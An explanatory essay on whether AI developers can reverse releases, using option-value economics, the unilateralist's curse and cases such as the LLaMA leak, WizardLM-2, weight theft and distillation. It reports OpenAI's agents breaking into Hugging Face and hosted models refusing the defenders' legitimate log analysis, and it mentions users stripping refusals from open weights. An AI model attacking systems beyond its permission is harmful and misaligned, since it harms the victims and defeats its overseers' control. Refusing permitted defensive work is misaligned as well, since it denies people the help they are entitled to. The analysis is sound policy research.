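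Revoking accounts would be a weak defence against a customer that spreads its queries across many of them. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and a busy programmer could have as many. A developer would have to spot the pattern across many accounts, and by then the customer might have most of the answers it wanted.

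A day later, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technical method that companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show they distil Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

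The two governments agree that distillation is common, and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. They disagree about whether the Chinese companies obtained the answers improperly. The ministry's point about American companies does not settle this, because anyone may download an openly published Chinese model, whereas the agencies allege that the Chinese companies evaded bans and broke terms of use. The ministry also called some of those terms unfair, particularly the geographical restrictions, which is a reasonable complaint about competition but does not answer the allegation that companies broke them. Whoever is right, a developer that puts a capable model online should expect some customers to use its answers to train models with some of the same abilities.

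### Why nobody can recall published weights

A limited release of model weights can quickly become a public one. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the whole package on the internet forum 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

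Meta had approved applicants case by case. After the leak, it sent copyright takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports. The torrent did not depend on GitHub. Meta defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness.

In a US Senate (2023) letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley granted that openness helps research and competition, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved. The number matters because a single leak is enough to let the weights spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher independently has a 1% chance of leaking them. With 20 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each researcher,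 but approving many more of them can easily cancel that gain.

If Tern's developer published the weights for everyone, it would lose control in several ways, starting with copying. Each download is a complete copy that works without the original. Even Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer deleted its page that evening, anyone who had finished downloading in the afternoon would still have the weights.

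People who have downloaded the model's files can pass them on. Some will upload them to other sites to be helpful, or because the developer's attempt to remove them has attracted interest. An open licence usually permits this. A restrictive licence gives the developer grounds for takedown requests, but the developer must first find each public copy, and new copies can appear in countries whose courts ignore such requests.

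Other people will keep their copies private. Tern can run on a machine with no internet connection, where its developer cannot count the users or read their requests.

Users will also change the files, compressing Tern to fit cheaper computers, fine-tuning it for their own work or removing its refusals. A website can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but almost any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. After a few months, "Tern" would be a family of related models, some trained or distilled from others, and a search for the original would miss many of them.

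If the developer later discovers a serious fault and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it. This is a smaller problem with ordinary software, because a security fix for a web browser protects the person who installs it. A fix that makes a model better at refusing to write attack programs protects other people from the model's user, so the users it is meant to stop have the least reason to install it. They can keep using the old version even if honest users upgrade.

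Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 about as quickly as anyone could hope, but others already had copies. A research team at the company announced the model on 15 April 2024 and removed it within hours. Through its Hugging Face account, WizardLM, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for offensive or harmful output, and promised to release the model again soon. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, from the hosting company OctoAI, describes how the company was already offering it to customers.

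One of those copies, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal. Its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so the uploader had a good legal case for sharing the model. Microsoft had also announced a third, medium-sized version for the following days but had not uploaded it before the withdrawal, so it kept full control over that version.

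Withdrawing an open-weight model still makes it harder to find and may persuade respectable hosting companies to drop it. That would keep some casual users away but do little to stop a determined attacker. When Altman delayed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, one reason he gave was that "Once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," according to Silicon UK.

### Theft

A developer that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen, and the thief gets everything that a public download would have provided. Unlike the person who leaked LLaMA, a spy agency would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer might not know that it had lost control of the weights. The theft would also give honest researchers none of the large benefits they get from a published model.

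RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the building. It proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker, from amateurs up to the best-funded states. In one example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. RAND recommended keeping weights on fewer systems, letting fewer people reach them and hardening the interfaces through which someone could extract them. It judged in 2024 that developers could take all its priority measures within a year and that none was in wide use.

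In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) says this suggests they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes. But Anthropic's August risk report had already described the company's security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

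As ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out, the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. In the nearest public case, described in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultants Edouard and Jeremie Harris say they learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen, but they do not say whether this included model weights.

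Better security slows development. Anthropic told reporters that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. Until a developer's security reaches the level that RAND considers necessary, the most capable governments may be able to obtain weights that it keeps private. This risk begins when the developer trains the model, whatever it later decides about release.

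### Publishing a method

Weights are large, need suitable hardware and lose their appeal as better models appear, whereas a method can fit on a few pages, and anyone who understands it can use it with another model or with none. If Tern discovered a new way of breaking into bank systems and its developer published the details, people who had read them could still use the method after the developer withdrew the model.

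On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced a discovery of this sort. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, which might have helped a rival work out how hard the search had been.

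Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the attacks was just as irreversible, but neither affected any system in use, so criminals had little to gain from the details. Cryptographers could use the details to avoid adopting a weak scheme.

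The companies can reverse a decision to withhold a method by publishing it later, but they could not reverse publication. Even without the method, a competitor now knows that weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. The companies accepted this because people who run vulnerable systems need to know to replace them.

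It is unclear how long the secret will last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both to suspend their cryptography research. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies suggested in a statement that they were continuing, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest models in the world, and a competitor might need several months to catch up. Secrecy could therefore give defenders useful time even if it cannot last.

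Defenders can use this time to make the method useless, which is rarely possible with a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. If everyone replaced the vulnerable cryptography, publishing the attack would do little harm to new messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own move to post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Old messages are harder to protect. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a message they recorded in 2026 keeps its old encryption after the sender changes systems.

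## How should irreversibility change the decision?

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o because of something it learned after the launch. A developer that publishes a model's weights also learns things after the launch, but it can do much less about them. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much weight a decision should give to losing the ability to act on what is learned later. They were writing about forests and wild land, but their reasoning also applies to AI models.

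### Option value

The economist Claude Henry considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Nobody knew how much people would value the forests later. A planner could estimate their average value, compare it with the road's value and choose the larger. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the same idea independently in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

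The averages leave out the value of learning before deciding, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows with an example. A forest may contain very valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it does and only 60 if it does not, while waiting a while and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits to find out can get 320 by keeping the forest in the first case and 140 by clearing it in the second, but a planner who commits today must make the same choice for both.

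Fisher returned to the subject with a colleague, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a clear version of the mathematics. In simplified notation, let P be the future value of preserving the land and D the future value of developing it. Someone who will learn nothing more can only pick the better average, max(E[P], E[D]), where E stands for an average weighted by probability. Someone who will learn the true values before choosing can expect E[max(P, D)]. The difference is the option value of leaving the land alone for now:

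OV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It is never negative, because a person who receives new information is free to ignore it.

Fisher and Hanemann estimated the option value of preserving a mountainous part of Mexico where a search had turned up a wild, perennial relative of maize. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so immediate development was worthwhile only if it brought at least that much more in the first period than preservation did. A planner who ignored the option value would have developed the land for any gain in the first period.

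Option value is thus an extra cost of the irreversible choice, and a large enough benefit can justify paying it.

### Should Tern's developer wait?

Suppose that releasing Tern would benefit society by 100 units, with a 10% chance that it would also cause 600 units of harm. The developer does not know whether Tern is dangerous.

The developer could publish Tern's weights today. It could instead release Tern in a form it can recall, such as a hosted service, and withdraw the model if harm appears. We assume that a tenth of the harm would happen before the recall and that the developer would then lose the whole benefit. The third option is to wait for a test that always recognises a dangerous model, but the delay would cut the benefit to 80.

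| Choice | If Tern is safe (90%) | If Tern is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no recall | 100 | 100 − 600 = −500 | 40 |
| Release now, with recall | 100 | −60 | 84 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release with no recall | 80 | 80 − 600 = −520 | 20 |

Waiting for the test is worth 72, while publishing now is worth 40. A developer using a simple expected-value sum would still publish, because 40 is better than nothing. If the developer can recall Tern, releasing it now is worth 84 and waiting is a mistake. Waiting is better only when the release is irreversible, even though Tern's abilities and the chance of harm are the same in both cases.

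The last row separates the effect of the delay from the value of the test. Delay alone reduces the value of publishing from 40 to 20. The test then adds 52, because it gives the developer a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 520. This 52 is the option value as Fisher and Hanemann define it, and it is much larger than the 20 lost to the delay.

A recallable release is better than waiting only if the developer can recall the model quickly. If a share *h* of the harm happens before the developer withdraws Tern, the release is worth 90 − 60*h*, which is more than the value of waiting only when *h* is below 30%. OpenAI took up to five days to withdraw its flattering update in 2025. That might be quick enough for harm that builds up over months, such as bad advice. But a thief can copy a company's files in an afternoon, so switching Tern off a week later would do very little to prevent theft.

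No real test is perfect, either. Suppose the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. Waiting is then worth 20 + 52*s*, which beats publishing now if the test catches at least 38% of dangerous models. Even a test that misses six dangerous models in ten can therefore justify the wait. If the test also rejects one safe model in ten, it has to catch about 52% of the dangerous ones.

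These sums show formally why preparation matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also argues that, for open-weight models in general, everything the developer does before release matters more because nobody can reverse it. Tern's developer could improve the test or help likely victims protect themselves. If the banks' repairs cut the possible harm from 600 to 280, publishing at once would be worth 72, as much as waiting for the perfect test. Banks can continue their repairs after publication, but a better test could no longer prevent anyone from obtaining Tern.

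The calculations so far count benefits and harms to everyone. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory that weighs its own profit against only the share of the harm it bears. If Tern's developer received half of any benefit and bore a tenth of any harm, publishing now would be worth 44 to the company and waiting for the perfect test only 36. Even a developer that understood option value would therefore have a commercial reason to publish now, although waiting is much better for society.

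### If a rival will release it anyway

Suppose a rival is certain to publish a model with the same abilities and dangers as Tern. Tern's developer waits, the perfect test shows that Tern is dangerous, and the developer withholds it. The rival's model causes the harm instead. Tern's developer has gained only some time for the banks to repair their software.

If the repairs made in the time gained cut the harm by a share *c*, waiting is worth 72 − 60(1 − *c*), which exceeds 40 only if *c* is more than about 47%. This calculation omits any benefit from the rival's model, which would lower the threshold somewhat.

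Whether a delay can achieve this depends on who moves faster. Commey considers a head start in which selected defenders receive a model before its general release. The head start succeeds if the defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before capable attackers obtain a substitute elsewhere. The probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years.

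In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps, because attackers have usually won by then. Commey's main assumptions favor defenders, who need about five months while attackers need just over a year. With those rates, the formula gives a six-month head start a 60% chance of success. If success prevented all the harm and failure prevented none, a 60% chance would justify waiting but an 11% chance would not. Commey chose these rates for illustration, so a real developer would have to estimate its own.

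The 47% figure also depends on the rival's release being certain. The argument that "somebody else will do it" is much weaker if that release is only possible. If the rival releases with probability *r*, and the time gained by waiting prevents no harm, waiting is worth 72 − 60*r* and is still the better choice as long as *r* is below about 53%.

The argument is sometimes sound. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model, but open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss would have denied little of that knowledge to anyone who could run the other two. A developer making the same argument about a rival's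 future model has much less evidence, and if it wants to publish, it has a motive to overestimate *r*.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. If any one of them can release it, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

Suppose ten developers who care only about the common good are each deciding whether to release a capability, and releasing it would be a mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 40%.

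*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the probability that at least one of *N* people mistakenly takes an action as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each person's independent probability of making that mistake. Nobody in the model is selfish, and people are as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. But the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be further above the true value when more people are involved.

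Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this. Austin thought a few rabbits would provide some hunting and do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them costs money and some harm may happen first. If one of the ten developers wrongly launched a hosted model, the other nine could try to persuade it to withdraw the model, but they could do very little if it had published the weights.

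Greater care by each developer helps less than one might expect. Ten developers would each have to reduce their chance of error from 5% to about 0.5% to bring their combined risk down to 5%.

The 40% figure assumes that developers make errors independently. In practice, they read the same research and sometimes hire the same outside testers, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their judgements always agreed, the combined risk would be 5%, the same as for one developer. Commercial pressure, however, increases the combined risk. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 10%, and the errors were independent, the combined risk would be 65%.

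Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, although this may be impossible if the evidence is dangerous. A developer could also set itself a higher standard by asking what it would believe if all the others had decided against release, since its own decision matters only in that case. Or the group could vote and accept the result. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about three in a million. Developers that cannot talk to each other could try to predict how such a vote would go.

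Researchers have acted together before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Such agreements work only if everyone who could act joins, and laws in one country do not bind developers in another.

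The same arithmetic is also an argument against giving too many people a veto. If ten reviewers must all approve a safe model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases "spoiling", and their remedies apply here too.

A more awkward objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that much of what is recognised as progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been good for the world.

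Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. The second answer seems logically right to me, but it means somebody has to judge whether a given group leans towards deference or towards acting alone.

 AI companies compete to launch first, so too much deference is unlikely to be their problem.

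The curse also bears on the claim that a rival will release anyway. If nine other developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing, the chance that at least one does is 37%. That is below the 53% limit, so Tern's developer should wait even if the time gained prevents no harm. But release becomes certain if all ten developers publish because they assume it is inevitable.

### When delay is irreversible too

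In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a rule for regulators based on option value. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For Tern, the option costs the 20 lost by delaying.

Sunstein's main example, global warming, shows that irreversibility does not always favour caution, because both acting and waiting can close off choices. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait for better science. But according to the OECD chapter, warming continues during the wait, and the damage may be permanent.

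Holding back an AI model can also do permanent damage. If Tern would have found the flaw that let criminals into a hospital's computers, releasing it a month later does not undo the attack. The example includes such losses in the fall from 100 to 80, but they could be larger. With a perfect test, waiting is better until the delay destroys about 56% of the benefit. With a test that catches only half of dangerous models, waiting is better only until the delay destroys about 26%.

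Keeping a model under one company's control also risks lasting loss. Commey's examples are a break-in at the provider, political capture of the provider, and a failure that hits every user at once. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 25.8% of the combinations when these losses were small and in 12.7% when they were large. These percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they changed a great deal when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of the assumptions.

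Waiting and publishing the weights both have irreversible effects, but a developer that waits loses benefits gradually and can stop the losses at any time by releasing the model. Publishing the weights gives up the choice of whether to release all at once. This difference favours a short delay with a review date much more than an indefinite one.

### What a delay has to teach

Waiting without learning is the worst choice in the table, worth half as much as publishing today. The OECD chapter states the general rule that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A developer that announces a three-month pause should therefore be able to name the test it will run or the defence it will build in that time.

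Whether developers learn anything by delaying deployment depends on what their staff do with the time. Some models of AI development leave this out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which analyses a race to build human-level AI, links safety directly to the time spent before deployment, so developers always learn something by waiting.

The value of extra safety research also depends on when a developer does it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer that can add one period of safety research while building ever stronger models. An early period protects more of the later models. A late one can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would have gone out of date. The calculation also includes the danger during the research period, because an unreleased model can still do harm,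 as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Sometimes the only way to learn about an irreversible step is to take it. Fisher and Hanemann assume that people can study a wild plant without clearing its habitat. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, assumes instead that only the irreversible step produces information, and shows that the case for waiting can then disappear. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

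AI models fall between the two. OpenAI's internal use showed that some faults appear only when people work with a model, but that use can be limited and reversible. A developer can learn much of what it needs from a hosted release before it decides whether to release the weights. It cannot learn everything that strangers will do with the weights, but it can ask its own experts to try removing the safeguards.

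The 10% chance of harm is another weak point, because no developer has a long enough record of similar releases to calculate it. One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* reworks the theory for someone who follows this rule under total uncertainty. Its results are similar to the standard ones, but with important differences in size. Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case when it could be catastrophic, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count.

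Applied strictly, however, the rule would forbid ever releasing Tern unless the test were perfect, because publishing now could end at −500 and publishing after an imperfect test could end at −520, while never publishing is worth 0. It would forbid release even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The rule makes sense for harm that society could not recover from, but it would block almost every useful model if developers applied it to ordinary damage.

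A developer can often decide without a precise probability. With the other figures unchanged, waiting for the perfect test is better than irreversible release whenever the chance of harm is above about 3.8%. Experts who disagree over whether it is 8% or 12% can therefore agree to wait. If their estimates run from 1% to 20%, they can compare how bad each mistake would be. Waiting is worse by about 15 if the true chance is 1%, and releasing is worse by 84 if it is 20%.

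## What is lost when a model is held back?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private avoids a mistake it could never undo, but much of the loss falls on people who would have used the weights. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

They wanted an AI model to help them analyze the long log of the agents' actions, which meant showing it real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Open Source For You (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models that declined.

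The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own servers. In hours rather than the usual days, they reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

Nobody at Hugging Face knew yet whose agents had attacked. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was refusing to help Hugging Face, turned out to be one of the models used in the attack, where it ran without its usual filters.

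Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident.

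This is good evidence that defenders can need a model that nobody can refuse them. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, since GLM-5.2 was already public and was capable enough. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. Earlier admission might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to an outside company, OpenAI, whose agents had stolen them.

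### What people do with weights

Defence is one of several benefits lost when a model is held back. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: transparency, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power and profit.

Anyone with the weights can check a developer's claims without asking permission, using the same tools an attacker would. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of publishing the most capable models, argues that businesses need to be able to do this before they build a model into their products. They could look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to plant security holes in code, though having the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that weights reveal little about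 the training data, so outsiders with only the weights cannot tell whether the model saw a test's answers during training.

Some safety research is impossible through a chat window. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, need to measure and alter its internal activity. Other scientists need the same model years later to repeat an experiment, but companies regularly retire hosted models. Safety filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that needed a model without them to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech.

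A hospital can run downloaded weights on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. With a hosted model, it has to rely on the provider's promise of confidentiality. Local use also suits places with poor internet connections, and people can adapt the weights to languages and trades that a large developer has little reason to serve. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, though the count does not show how many of them people use.

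### Price and power

A company that is the only host of a model sets its price. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that when the weights are public, any business with servers can sell access, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Uren describes a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The typical gap is smaller, and the Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's strength in this market to state subsidies. The committees did not estimate the cost of running a model on one's own hardware.

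Price matters most to small companies. Nearly 200 startups told the US administration that they could not afford frontier models and relied on Chinese open-weight models, according to CEPA, a think tank. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60% of American usage in August 2026 went to open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers may shop around more than most, which would raise this share, but the figures also leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

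Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include OpenAI and Google, argues that open weights encourage competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models. Many of the signatories sell chips or hosting, and free models bring them customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect of open weights on market concentration as a gap in the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to do little to change the market for specialised hardware, which has few suppliers.

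The developer of a hosted model has power over more than its price, because it alone decides what the model may discuss and who may use it. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to automate their work with tools rented from a few companies. Those companies can also lose control of their own service. During the forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, customers lost access whether or not they had done anything wrong, while people with downloaded models could keep working.

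Publishing weights does not end dependence, though. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out that an open licence helps few people if the data, computers and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. For example, a village clinic would have the legal right to run Kimi K3 but not the 64 chips. If thousands of products use the same open model, they also share its faults, which nobody can fix centrally.

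### What would publishing Tern add?

These benefits have to be weighed against the harm that publication causes, which may be much less than the harm a model could help somebody do. If Tern can explain a trick that is already in every hacking manual, publishing Tern adds almost nothing to the danger from that trick. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from an open-weight model compared with closed models, web searches and other existing technology.

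One proposal is to work through six steps for each threat separately. This has been tried on the automated search for software flaws, which is Tern's speciality.

They first identified the threat and the people behind it, from lone hackers to states, and then asked what those people could already do. Attackers had long had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. Attackers also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.

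Companies already search their own code for flaws, pay outsiders who report them, and layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence in early 2024 that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. A hosted model would be easier to monitor, but a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it.

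The fifth step was to ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Finally, Kapoor and colleagues listed their assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On that basis, they judged the marginal risk low.

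Tern's developer could not simply reuse this verdict in 2026. OpenAI had since rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, so the last assumption was no longer safe. Hugging Face had worse access to AI than its attacker, at least for a few days. The baseline had also changed, so Tern's developer would have to compare Tern with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as well as with Metasploit. Publishing Tern adds little danger if those models find the same flaws with the same effort, but it adds nearly all of the danger if only Tern finds them.

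The method does not always favour release. It showed a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made them much easier to produce and defences were poor. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits, what is lost by not releasing, and dangers nobody has thought of.

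AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk, as they would with any other general-purpose technology. This rule is sensible for products that can be recalled, but with model weights the evidence may arrive too late to act on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. The AI Frontiers essay is closer to its opponents than its title suggests, because it concedes that weights may be impossible to withdraw and would accept a requirement for outside testing and a documented decision before release.

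### Small additions add up

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose every release raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the models before it. A developer that considers only the risk each release adds could approve all of them. But after four releases the risk is about 22% higher than at the start, and after fifteen it has more than doubled. If society had decided to tolerate a 20% increase, the fourth release would exceed that limit, even though it added only 5%, like the others.

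The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem and says developers or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) similarly warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

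I find this objection convincing as a criticism of judging releases one at a time, but it is less helpful to a single developer. If fifteen similar models are already public, withholding Tern prevents only Tern's own 5%, and its users lose all its benefits. A limit on total risk works only if it binds the other developers too. Total risk can also fall, because better defences may remove more risk than a new model adds.

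Whether defences improve quickly enough depends on the threat. Microsoft's letter argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they give customers more control, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

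Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells hosted models that compete with open ones. The biological example still counts strongly against any general claim that openness favours defence, but it does not refute the claim for software, where the tool that finds a flaw can often help repair it. Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that tests rather than assumptions would settle the question.

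### How official views have moved

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended leaving publication unrestricted for the time being while the government monitored the risks, tracked how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and prepared to act. It acknowledged that, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release.

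Two years later, US officials discussed responding to Kimi K3 with sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. The officials backed off after protests from Silicon Valley. On 4 August 2026, the White House told American AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary pre-release testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exemption applied "at least for now".

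A voluntary programme could hardly have compelled Moonshot to take part, but the exemption means that government testers skip the models that nobody can withdraw and examine only those that developers could. The reasoning about irreversibility implies that models that can't be withdrawn should have priority for testing.

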